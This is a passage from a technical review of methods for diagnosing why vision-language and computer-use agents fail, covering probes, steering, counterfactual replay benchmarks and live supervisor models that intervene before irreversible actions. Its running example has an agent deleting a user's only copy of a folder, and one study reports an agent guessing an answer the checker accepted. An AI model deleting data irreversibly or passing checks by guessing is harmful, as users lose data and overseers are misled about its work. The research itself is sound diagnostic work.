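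The labels also predicted which remedy would work, which is a good reason to take them seriously. On questions about small objects in large photographs, Qwen was right 49.0% of the time when its boxes were wrong. Accuracy rose to 77.6% with a more detailed image but was 48.3% with written reasoning. On geometry problems that Qwen failed even with the text version, written reasoning raised accuracy from 32.3% to 68.2%, while a more detailed image raised it only to 34.1%.

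But drawing boxes is a separate skill from seeing. On the photographs with small objects, another model, InternVL3.5-8B, drew correct boxes for about one question in 191. It still answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.1% when it had no image. InternVL evidently got information from the images that it could not mark with a box. An investigator using this test alone would classify nearly all its errors as failures to see.

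### Naming the obstacle and getting past it

For an agent that moves, the third step is choosing a path instead of an answer. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs on 1,931 routes through reconstructed street and indoor scenes with obstacles such as traffic cones and overhanging branches. The models wrote directions for pedestrians and wheelchair users, and planned movements for a drone and a four-legged robot.

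For each route, the researchers recorded whether the model's written output named the obstacle correctly and whether its planned path reached the goal without a collision. Crossing the two gives a table with four cells. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it looks like this:

| | Path succeeded | Path failed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle named correctly | 4.5% | 16.7% |
| Obstacle named wrongly | 20.1% | 58.7% |

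Llama's paths were slightly more likely to succeed when it named the obstacle wrongly. It named the obstacle correctly on 4.5 + 16.7 = 21.2% of routes, and succeeded on 4.5 / 21.2 of those, or about 21%. It named the obstacle wrongly on the other 78.8%, and succeeded on 20.1 / 78.8 of those, or about 26%. So although the bottom right cell is the largest, the table doesn't show that Llama fails because it doesn't recognise obstacles.

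The difference is small enough to be chance. The other six models succeeded about 1 to 7 percentage points more often when they named the obstacle correctly. In all seven, naming the obstacle correctly made little difference to the path, so a correct verbal report may not be what guides the action.

It made little difference here for several reasons. The success figures in the table match those for the drone, and on 71% of the routes the drone could ignore the obstacle because of its flying height. The prompt for planning movements also supplied the obstacle's position and the side on which to pass it. A model given that information hardly needs to identify the obstacle as a cone or a fence. The written output also seems to come from the directions for other users, in which case the model gave the name and the path in response to two separate requests.

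Hu and colleagues warn that the four cells categorize outcomes and do not establish causes. A model may name a cone correctly and still be wrong about where it is, so even the top right cell can contain misperceptions, although their table's caption labels it "pure planning failure". An investigator could test perception better by asking the agent about the fact its action depends on. For a drone, that might be the height of the branch, and for the bookkeeper's agent it is the year in the folder's name.

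### Checking each capability against its own oracle

Some agents have separate parts whose outputs a tester can inspect one by one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanTest, a system built to test three such agents, which navigate simulated homes by following spoken-style instructions. CanTest has an oracle, or source of correct answers, for each capability. It compares the agent's output with the oracle's answer and records an error if the two differ too much.

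| Capability | What CanTest compares | How the oracle can err |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The objects and positions the agent reports, with those found by an image-tagging model | The tagging model may overlook or mislabel an object |
| Memory | What the agent recalls, with the tagging model's record of earlier views | Tagging mistakes carry over, and the agent may have dropped details it did not need |
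| Planning | The planned route, with a near-optimal route from a program that has the full map | Another route may be just as good |
| Decision | The action taken, with the agent's own earlier plan | Sensibly abandoning a bad plan counts as an error |

For perception and memory, a language model judges how similar two descriptions are, and it may also make mistakes. For example, the agent may report a desk where the tagging model reports a table, and whether that difference matters depends on the instruction.

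CanTest's categories also differ from the four kinds of failure. A "decision" error in CanTest is a departure from the plan, so it resembles an execution error more than a misjudgment. Planning errors include both misunderstanding the instruction and planning a foolish route after seeing and remembering everything correctly.

CanTest finds the error responsible for a failed run by replacing a faulty output with the oracle's answer and letting the agent continue. It attributes the failure to the earliest error whose correction makes the run succeed. Chen and colleagues then used the oracles' answers to repair the failures they had found. Between 81.3% and 96.7% of the repairs worked, depending on the agent and the capability. The rates were lowest for memory and highest for decisions.

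They take this as evidence that the oracles are accurate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if replacing the faulty output rescued the run, which partly explains the high repair rate. A route from a program with the full map could also rescue an agent whatever had gone wrong earlier. Suppose the agent mistakes a bedroom door for a cupboard and plans a detour, and the tagging model makes the same mistake about the door. Replacing the plan would get the agent to the bedroom, so CanTest would record a planning error even though the agent had misperceived the door.

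Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on expert programs and has so far worked only in simulation. In a real home, nobody has a perfect map or a complete list of objects. They suggest having people check the most important objects and points on the route.

### Facts inside the network

All these tests use the model's output, but a VLM may encode a fact it doesn't report, or report one it doesn't use. To look for unreported facts, researchers train probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact about an image, such as whether it contains a pedestrian, from the numerical activity in one layer of the network. If the probe succeeds on images it wasn't trained on, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

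In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used probes on VLMs small enough for a car's onboard computer. They generated sets of simulated street scenes that were identical except for one feature. Probes could detect whether an object was present from the middle of the vision encoder, the part that first processes the image, to the last layer of the language model. It was much harder to detect which way an object faced. Even an object's presence became harder to detect the farther away it was.

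Theodoridis and colleagues call an error a perceptual failure if the probe cannot find the fact, and a cognitive failure if the probe finds it but the model answers wrongly. The first label may be wrong, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. They say that by "not encoded" they mean only "not linearly encoded".

Cognitive failures seem to be common. Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that VLMs did worse than their own vision encoders on several visual tasks, although the visual information was preserved as it passed through the language model. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports an example from a task in which the model must say which numbered dot a line segment points to. A probe on the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-32B was off by 0.71 dots on average, while the model's own answers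 to two versions of the question were off by 4.22 and 5.60. The encoder had evidently passed on the line's angle accurately, so a better encoder would not have prevented the error.

A model can carry the correct count internally and still give a wrong one. According to *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), probes can read the true number of objects early in the network, while the number the model will give takes shape only in the last layers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined cases where Qwen models, shown edited pictures like that of the pig, gave the familiar number instead of the one shown. In 49.8% of these cases for a small model and 62.5% for a larger one, a probe at an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% before the familiar one took over. The researchers counted only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate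 on new examples. In those cases, failure to see the extra leg would be a poor explanation for the wrong answer.

The evidence isn't always so clear. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that answer "no" when an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Probes detected the condition inside these models better than chance, but the signal was weaker than in models that answered well, and it faded towards the output. Picking the best layer after seeing the results also inflated the probe's score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one model's best layer scored 0.634, but only 0.578 when the researchers chose the layer without looking at the test cases. A signal this faint may be too weak for the model to act on, so it would be misleading to say that the model saw the collapsed lung and ignored it.

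Even a strong signal doesn't prove that the model uses it, as the experiment with red circles showed. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in detecting hazards on building sites, therefore intervened in the network to test separately whether the model used the signal.

### Changing a belief without changing the action

*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) makes such interventions in a simple cooperative game. Two characters on a grid each hold a lever that keeps a gate open, and a third, the traveller, has to pass through both gates. A lever-holder should let go only after seeing the traveller cross. The crossing happens within the lever-holder's view in some versions and out of sight in others. The researchers asked four VLMs whether the lever-holder saw the crossing, whether the lever-holder could know about it, and whether to release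 the lever.

Linear probes could read the lever-holder's belief from the networks with 78% to 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then steered the networks, pushing their activity towards or away from that belief. For one lever-holder, reversing the direction of the push changed 15% to 41% of the answers about what the character saw and 29% to 40% of those about what the character could know. It changed at most 6% of the answers about what to do, and none in two of the four models.

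Majumdar and colleagues checked several other explanations. Removing the belief signal, like adding to it, barely changed the choice of action, and none of twelve rewritten prompts made the models act on the belief. The same steering technique did change answers about simple coloured shapes, so it could affect the models. By default, the models advised the lever-holder to keep holding in every version of the game.

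This comes close to showing that a model can represent a fact, report it when asked and still not use it to choose an action. But the models usually said that the lever-holder had seen the crossing even when it happened out of sight, so the signal may partly track whether the traveller crossed rather than what the lever-holder saw. The paper's statistical bound also doesn't rule out that steering improves action accuracy by up to 18.7 percentage points, so the counts of changed answers are better evidence. A more complex representation of the belief could also affect the action without responding to this kind of steering. All four models are fairly small, and a grid with levers is very different from a desktop or a street.

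If the bookkeeper's agent had the same defect, it could correctly name both folders and say that the 2026 folder has no copy, yet still delete that folder for reasons unconnected with either answer. A verdict of misjudgment would then be wrong, because it implies that the agent weighed the loss of the folder and accepted it. Outside investigators of closed models such as Claude and GPT normally can't use steering to rule this out, because steering requires access to the inside of the network. They can still change what the agent receives and see whether it acts differently.

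## Changing one step and replaying the run

Counterfactual replay means restoring a run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue. If the changed run succeeds much more often than an unchanged one, the change caused the improvement. This is the most direct test of cause. Someone reading a finished log can see that a misread folder name came before a bad deletion, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading alone cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They want anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to change that thing, rerun the agent from the same point and report the result.

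### What to change

In the bookkeeper's case, an agent deletes the 2026 invoices instead of the 2025 ones. An investigator with a copy of the disk could restore it to the moment before the click and make any of these changes:

| Change | In the bookkeeper's case | What it suggests if the run then succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the observation | Supply a screenshot with legible folder names | Misperception, because the agent acts well once it has the missing fact |
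| Correct the stated belief | Add a sentence saying that "last year" means 2025 | Misinterpretation, if the agent already had the facts |
| Replace the action | Click Invoices_2025 instead | The run was still recoverable, but the kind of failure remains open |

Correcting the agent's belief can also supply a fact it missed, so it's best to correct the observation first. If the agent still chooses the wrong folder with a sharp screenshot, the investigator can tell it that the upper folder is called "Invoices_2026" without explaining what that implies. If the agent then chooses correctly, it had probably overlooked the name. If it chooses correctly only after the investigator explains "last year", it had misinterpreted the request.

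If correcting the agent's facts or beliefs doesn't help, the remaining possible causes are misjudgment and execution error. To test for an execution error, the investigator can send the click that the agent said it intended. Substituting the right click instead would fix all four of the bookkeeper's runs, so it would not distinguish their causes. *ToolAnchor* (2026) replaces an agent's written thought and action together, so it is unclear which of the two mattered.

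In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the first kind of change to find out whether information was missing, degraded, buried or polluted. They keep everything before a decision fixed, edit only what the model sees at that point, and compare several actions sampled with and without the edit. The run doesn't continue, so the test shows whether the next decision improves but not whether the task would have succeeded.

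In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) corrected agents' false beliefs. They collected 100 cases from a text-based household simulation in which an agent ignored something in its latest observation, such as a knife on the table in front of it, and used yes-or-no questions to track what the agents believed. Before acting, the agents had no firm belief about the fact in question. After acting, but before reading the result, they held a strong, wrong belief, which the result barely changed. When the researchers appended a description of the true state, the agents' beliefs became correct and their success rate rose markedly.

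The agents acted better once they had the right belief, which is good evidence against misjudgment. However, the added description may also have included facts the agents had not yet discovered.

If correcting an agent's belief does not fix its action, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent's written beliefs may not control its actions. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removed objects from the scenes given to driving models. The models' reasoning no longer mentioned the removed objects, but their planned paths did not always follow the manoeuvre stated in that reasoning. If an agent like this ignores a corrected belief, it would be premature to attribute the failure to misjudgment.

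The apparent source of a correction matters too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers presented the same wrong claims either as a model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims weren't presented as their own thoughts. A correction that works as a message from the bookkeeper might therefore fail if it is written into the agent's own reasoning.

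The investigator also has to restore the agent's environment to its state before the damage. If the 2026 folder is already gone and the investigator only edits the history to show the agent clicking the right folder, the history and the disk will be in a combination that could never have occurred in a real run.

### Telling a repair from a lucky second attempt

Some of the recoveries in *CUADebug*'s guided re-runs were probably luck, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt without help. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 536 failed runs by multi-agent systems on web tasks. Restarting each task from scratch up to three times produced a success in 6.9% of cases.

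One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. In the failed run, the agent did not find the weather records. After a restart it still did not find them, but it guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the checker accepted the answer. Chance could also make an agent fail a task it had previously completed. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

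Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark from October 2026, control for luck with a placebo. They restore a failed run to the state just before a chosen step, execute a replacement action and let the same agent continue on its own. They do this five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo. If $n_{\text{new}}$ of the five continuations succeed with the replacement and $n_{\text{old}}$ succeed with the original action, the score in percentage points, which they call causal repair, is

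$$\text{causal repair} = 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{5}.$$

Subtracting $n_{\text{old}}$ removes the successes that the agent would have had anyway from that point.

The agents worked in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where they read policies, looked up orders, issued refunds and wrote to customers. A program checked the final records against the correct ones, down to the cent. Canale and Soulis wanted systematic failures, so they kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps.

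Thirteen models then tried to diagnose each run. Their input included the whole run and the fact that it had failed, but not the cause. Each model gave one step to change and one replacement action. The benchmark discarded or shortened any free text in the action so that a model could not use it to pass a plan to the agent.

In one of these runs, a customer wanted compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued refunds, emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The checker's only complaint concerned the email, which lacked required content. The models proposed these repairs:

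| Diagnosing model | Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | A new email at step 43 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | A new email at step 43 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Looking up an order at step 34 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Looking up a different order at step 34 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
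| Gemini 3.8 Flash | A different refund at step 42 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

For Grok 4.7, the difference is 100% minus 20%, or +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund that the checker had not faulted, and every continuation failed. With the original refund, the agent recovered three times out of five.

Over all 62 runs, Grok 4.7 had the highest average, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku reached +47.4 when Canale and Soulis raised its setting. Every model failed to repair the same five runs.

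Replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, without any diagnosis. Canale and Soulis describe this as the amount of luck that the placebo removes from every score, but at the steps the models chose, it removed only about 2 to 12 points. The agent recovered unaided more often when the replay began early in a run, with more decisions left to make differently, so the placebo is most needed for debugging methods that tend to intervene early.

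### Failures to look

In 33 of the 62 runs, some of the information was in images, such as a QR code on a packing label or a handwritten delivery date. In 17 of those, the agent never opened an image. Repairs of these 17 runs gained an average of 50.2 points, compared with 27.6 for the others, because the replacement action could open the image.

Two of the diagnosing models could not process images, yet they scored +42.4 and +39.4 on the image-based runs, close to the best score of +47.3. They could still tell the agent to look at the image. A developer who knew only that these agents failed on image tasks might have switched to a model with better vision, which does not help an agent that never looks. Whether such a failure counts as misperception depends on what the agent knew when it decided not to look, as with the bookkeeper's unopened note.

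Replacing an action can therefore correct what the agent observed. Across all the models' diagnoses, those that made the agent read something it had skipped averaged +41.1 points, and those that redid the faulty operation averaged +46.5. If making the agent read something repairs the run, that is evidence that the agent lacked information. If the diagnosing model instead supplies the correct refund, the agent may have misread the order, misunderstood the policy or ignored it.

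### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could stop these failures as they happened. Five models acted as supervisors, following 87 recorded runs (the 62 failures and 25 successes) step by step without knowing how they ended. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the action with another, but only once per run. They again measured the effect using replays with a placebo, and each intervention carried a five-point penalty.

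Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best net score, +29.1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, scored +27.5, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-6.1 Sol came last with +18.1, although it had been among the better models at explaining failures afterwards. On the 62 failing runs, without the penalty for intervening, it scored +30.6 as a supervisor and +45.2 as a diagnoser. Canale and Soulis found no significant difference between the two roles for the three other models they tested in both.

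GPT-6.1 Sol detected that runs were going wrong, intervening in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 successful ones. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent, so supervisors might have been responding to its style, but further checks found no sign of this.

During live runs, GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have had trouble choosing when to intervene and what to have the agent do. In the failing runs, 81% of its interventions had the agent read something rather than redo the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also intervened earlier than they did, and an agent that rereads the refund policy before its first refund can still misapply it at the tenth. After the fact, GPT-6.1 Sol could place the correction where the mistake was. Supervisors could act only before irreversible actions, but that rule explains little of the gap between its live and after-the-fact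 results, since 90% of its diagnoses had already named such a step.

### Why a successful repair may miss the original cause

Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or entering the correct amount at step 40 could rescue the run. Canale and Soulis give this example and accept both repairs as valid, since an operator mostly wants to know what works. They acknowledge that a study of why agents fail also needs labels for the original cause. In the run with the incomplete email, looking up an order at step 34 and rewriting the email at step 43 both earned +60 for some models, though they suggest different explanations.

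Related methods pick different steps in such cases. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that is given the right answer to propose a correction for each action in turn, starting from the first, and selects the earliest action whose correction leads to success. In the refund example, that would probably be step 5.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, has the agent choose again at each step, without any correction, and measures how much the outcome changes. Choosing again at an early step also means making every later choice again, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new choice still makes a detectable difference. That could be step 40, if the agent sometimes enters the right amount when it tries again. *AgenTracer* searches from the start without a placebo, so it may credit an early correction when the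 later choices merely turned out well by luck.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) try three replacements for each step and hold the step responsible if any leads to success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but they re-executed only the programming tasks. For mathematics, web search and medical questions, their system predicted from the log whether the repair would work, and those predictions account for 354 of the 555 repairs.

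A failed repair doesn't necessarily refute the diagnosis either. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edit the plan or a message in a multi-agent system and let the system continue from there, three times per edit. They consider a diagnosis refuted only if the agents carried out the change in at least two of the three runs and still made little or no progress.

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again did not help. In another case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no command for scrolling that far, so the result was inconclusive. Between 29% and 67% of the trials were inconclusive, depending on the set of tasks. After Ma and colleagues added the scrolling command and improved the handling of PDF files, the method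 solved three previously inconclusive cases.

### When two faults interact

A test that changes one thing at a time can mislead when a run has two faults. In a variation on the bookkeeper's case, the last digit of each folder name is illegible, and the agent is also inclined to delete the largest folder whenever the disk is nearly full. The investigator can supply a sharp screenshot, which corrects perception, or enforce a rule against deleting the only copy of anything, which corrects the decision. Replaying the run many times gives these success rates:

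| | Decision not corrected | Decision corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Perception not corrected | 10% | 20% |
| Perception corrected | 30% | 90% |

With only the sharp screenshot, the agent usually recognises the current folder but deletes it anyway. It usually misreads the name and believes a copy exists when given only the rule. Correcting perception alone adds 20 points, and correcting the decision alone adds 10. Correcting both adds 80, so summing the separate results understates the improvement by 50 points.

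Starting from the fully corrected agent gives the opposite problem. Removing the perception correction takes away 70 points, and removing the decision correction takes away 60. These losses total 130 points, more than the 80 available.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each correction's contribution over the two orders in which the investigator could make them:

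$$\phi_{\text{perception}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(30-10) + (90-20)\right] = 45$$

$$\phi_{\text{decision}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(20-10) + (90-30)\right] = 35$$

The two values add up to the full 80 points. They divide the credit for making both corrections, so they do not predict what either would achieve alone. A bookkeeper who improves only the screenshots should expect 20 points, not 45.

Shah applies the same method to the steps of a run. One test used an artificial system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing one step at a time gives each full responsibility and counts the failure twice. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. Their sum was very close to the correct total of 0.91.

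That is a useful check of the arithmetic, but real agents may have many more faults. With $n$ possible corrections there are $2^n$ combinations, and each needs many replays, so Shah estimates the values from a sample of orderings.

Canale and Soulis's results suggest that multiple faults are a problem in practice. In 13 of their 62 runs, the checker found three or more kinds of error in the final records, and single repairs averaged only +13.4 points. Single repairs averaged +73.5 points in 12 runs with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. One omission could explain both errors in those 12 runs, whereas the other 13 probably included separate mistakes that no single action could fix.

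### When replay does not restore the same world

A replay is more informative the more closely it matches the original run. Most software is harder to restore to an earlier state than Canale and Soulis's simulated office, which is deterministic. They could therefore re-execute the recorded actions and confirm that every observation was identical before making a change.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted the sequence from the beginning. Saving that position removed all the differences.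 Comparing only the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, and neither would comparing final task scores, because no score changed.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), Liu and Lu examined all 71 failed runs in an older collection from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They re-executed the agents' recorded code and accepted a reconstruction only if its printed output, database changes and test results matched the original in two attempts. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 passed.

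Most of the 26-run difference came from the text of login tokens. When only the databases and test results were compared, 66 runs passed with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. This looser standard was enough for re-executing recorded code, but it could be too loose for a live agent, which may respond differently to different text.

Even a reconstruction that passes every check can differ in ways that affect later steps. Liu and Lu found one run for which both methods of reconstruction passed, and added the same short program to the end of each reconstruction. After the program logged out, an earlier login token still worked in one reconstruction but not in the other, so the program could add a playlist in only one of them. If a proposed repair had relied on that token, its success would have depended on the method of reconstruction. Liu and Lu did not measure how often such differences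 would change a diagnosis.

The model and the outside world may also respond differently the second time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by another company. None of the four pairs they could compare matched, but a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its answers. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run, because it had received too many requests. Shah excludes real tools with side effects.

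After a real incident, there may be nothing to restore, as with the bookkeeper's deleted folder. If an investigator has kept the screenshot and can still use the same model, they could sharpen the image, ask the model for its next action many times and record the clicks without carrying them out. For a deletion, that comes close to a full replay, because the click largely determines the outcome. Replaying a car accident that develops over several seconds would require simulating the street and how other people would have reacted, and any mistake in the simulation could change the verdict.

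## What the studies find in computer-use and embodied agents

A replay can show what went wrong in one run. To find out which failures are common, researchers label many failed runs and count the labels, but their counts disagree widely. One group found a single misreading in more than a thousand steps. Another attributed most of a model's wrong answers about screens to failure to locate the right element. These studies differ in both the agents they examine and the way they count failures.

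### Whether the agent failed at all

A program usually decides whether a run succeeded, for instance by checking a file or a web address, and it can be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit of 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The tasks involved desktop programs (OSWorld), simulated websites (WebArena and VisualWebArena), business software (WorkArena) and research on the open web (AssistantBench). GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately judged every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

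Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the checker rejected the result. One WebArena agent, for example, correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts and was still marked as failed. In the other 7, the task or its environment was broken. An OSWorld task involving the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery information. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. Another 5 runs were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

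An investigator who trusted the original verdicts would have looked for the agent's mistake in 23 runs where the agent was not to blame. A reader could easily mistake the restaurant search for a case of the agent giving up too early.

The error rate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and on the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the rate ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of judgments. The audit found errors in none of the verdicts on WorkArena's 24 runs and in 21.7% of those on WebArena's 23, but these samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of how many recorded successes are wrong.

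Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and detected 8 wrongly rejected solutions, down from 14. Claude changed 13 verdicts and detected 6, down from 10.

The audit then assigned each genuine failure to the earliest mistake that made the run fail. Failures to check a result or respond to feedback accounted for 39.3%, planning failures for 35.2%, and execution and grounding failures for 13.9%. The rest were ambiguous or fitted none of these categories. The largest subcategory, with 36 of the 122 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

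That label describes what the agent did but doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have overlooked the words "No Results", which would be misperception, or read them and expected the next click to work, which would be misinterpretation. Because the scheme has no perception category, its percentages don't show how often agents misperceived. Choosing the wrong coordinates or control does seem to have been fairly rare, at 9 of the 122 runs. The two models agreed less on why the agent had failed (kappa 0.41) than on whether it had failed (kappa 0.71), so the diagnoses are also less reliable than the verdicts.

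### Full runs on phones and websites

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AppSim-Bench*, looked directly for misreadings. They built simulated versions of 17 phone apps and tested 19 agents on 557 tasks. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of the tasks. The researchers audited the numerical tasks in JD, a Chinese shopping app, more closely. JD displays so many prices, discounts and ratings that they expected misreadings to appear there if they were common anywhere.

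Agents based on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 62 runs of these tasks, with 1,287 steps in all. Feng and colleagues had people, rather than a model, compare each value the agent had read with the value on the screen, because a model that is prone to misreading can't reliably tell whether another has misread.

Feng and colleagues found one misreading, by the Gemini agent, and concluded that almost all the failures arose in reasoning. The misreading rate was 0.08% of steps. A single misreading can ruin a run, but misreading could still explain at most one of the 62 failed runs, or 1.6%. This is strong evidence about three capable models in one app. The researchers say that other apps still need checking and that weaker agents may misread more often.

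The audit could not count values that an agent never looked at. Feng and colleagues found this problem when they examined the 159 tasks that no agent had solved. One task asked for the total price of the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The right answer was 3,118.98, but the agents' answers clustered at totals such as 1,698.98 and 2,868.98. All of them were too low, as we would expect if the agents had stopped before the end of the list.

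Such an agent can read every price correctly and still lack a fact it needs, like the bookkeeper's agent that never opened the note. An agent can therefore have a misreading rate near zero and still misperceive often.

*EgoUseBench* tests web agents that also receive video from a camera worn by the user. For example, the user might ask for more of the tortillas in front of them, and the agent has to identify the product from the video before adding it to an online cart. Each of the 200 tasks has three versions. In the first, the agent gets the full requirements in writing and no video. In the second, it gets the whole recording before it starts. In the third, the video arrives as the agent works, and the user may change the request along the way.

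Four models failed 807 of these runs: GPT-6.1 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-6 Luna looked for the earliest uncorrected error that contributed to each failure, and a person reviewed cases where it gave no definite answer. The result was 604 labelled failures, which add up as follows across the four models:

| Category | Written requirements | Video in advance | Live video | Total |
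|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: relying on something the video contradicts | 0 | 33 | 33 | 66 (11%) |
| Intent: not resolving what the user means, or following an old request | 0 | 103 | 91 | 194 (32%) |
| Linking: choosing a web item that does not fit the request, or rejecting one that does | 74 | 111 | 112 | 297 (49%) |
| State control: invalid actions, or failing to carry out a choice on the site | 7 | 13 | 21 | 41 (7%) |
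| Verification: not catching a visible error in the result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 (1%) |

The zero for perception in the first column is weak evidence that the agents perceived accurately, because the definition of a perception error seems to refer to the video, which the agents in that version did not have. If an agent misread a product's size on the web page and chose the wrong product, the mistake would probably count as a linking error.

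A quarter of the failures (203) also have no label, so perception's share of all failures could be anywhere from 8%, if none of those were perception errors, to 33%, if all were.

The three versions also work as an experiment, because the written requirements give the agent a correct account of what the user wants. The four models failed 341 of 800 runs with live video and 130 of 800 with written requirements, 62% fewer. The requirements specify what was in the scene, which object the user meant and which request was the latest, so the reduction could come from correcting misperceptions, misinterpretations or both.

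A narrower test gave the agents only facts about the scene. It used 30 tasks in which new video could affect the agent's choice while the request stayed the same. With an alert that the scene had changed and a verified description of it, Terra and Kimi each succeeded on one more task than without help, and DeepSeek succeeded on four more. These results are consistent with perception errors causing a fairly low share of failures. But the sample is small, and the descriptions also caused some mistakes, as when DeepSeek chose a newly visible object instead of the one the user had asked for.

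### Questions about a single screen

In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that failures arise mainly before high-level planning. They tested 22 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, drawn from 23 existing datasets and divided equally among screens, first-person video, robotics, games and spatial planning. A typical screen question shows a screenshot and asks which of four points to click to carry out an instruction. The best model answered 58.5% of all questions correctly, and the best score on the screen questions was 47%.

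The researchers sampled wrong answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, together with its written reasoning. They drew up error categories by hand and had Gemini assign them. Gemini classed 78% of the wrong answers about screens as grounding errors, meaning that the model understood the goal but did not locate the right element. It often chose a similar or neighbouring one instead. Visual and spatial problems were also the most common in the other areas. In games, for example, 71% of the errors involved misreading the state of play, and in robotics 65% involved confusion about where objects were.

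The high share for screens partly reflects how Gupta and colleagues built the questions. Two of the four screen datasets test only whether a model can locate an element, which leaves little room for planning errors. Where a dataset had no wrong options, a model wrote them, and some were only a few pixels from the correct element. The researchers also removed questions that were too easy, and only about 22% of the original candidates passed all the checks. The questions help show where a model's vision fails, but they are a poor sample of the screens an agent sees in ordinary work.

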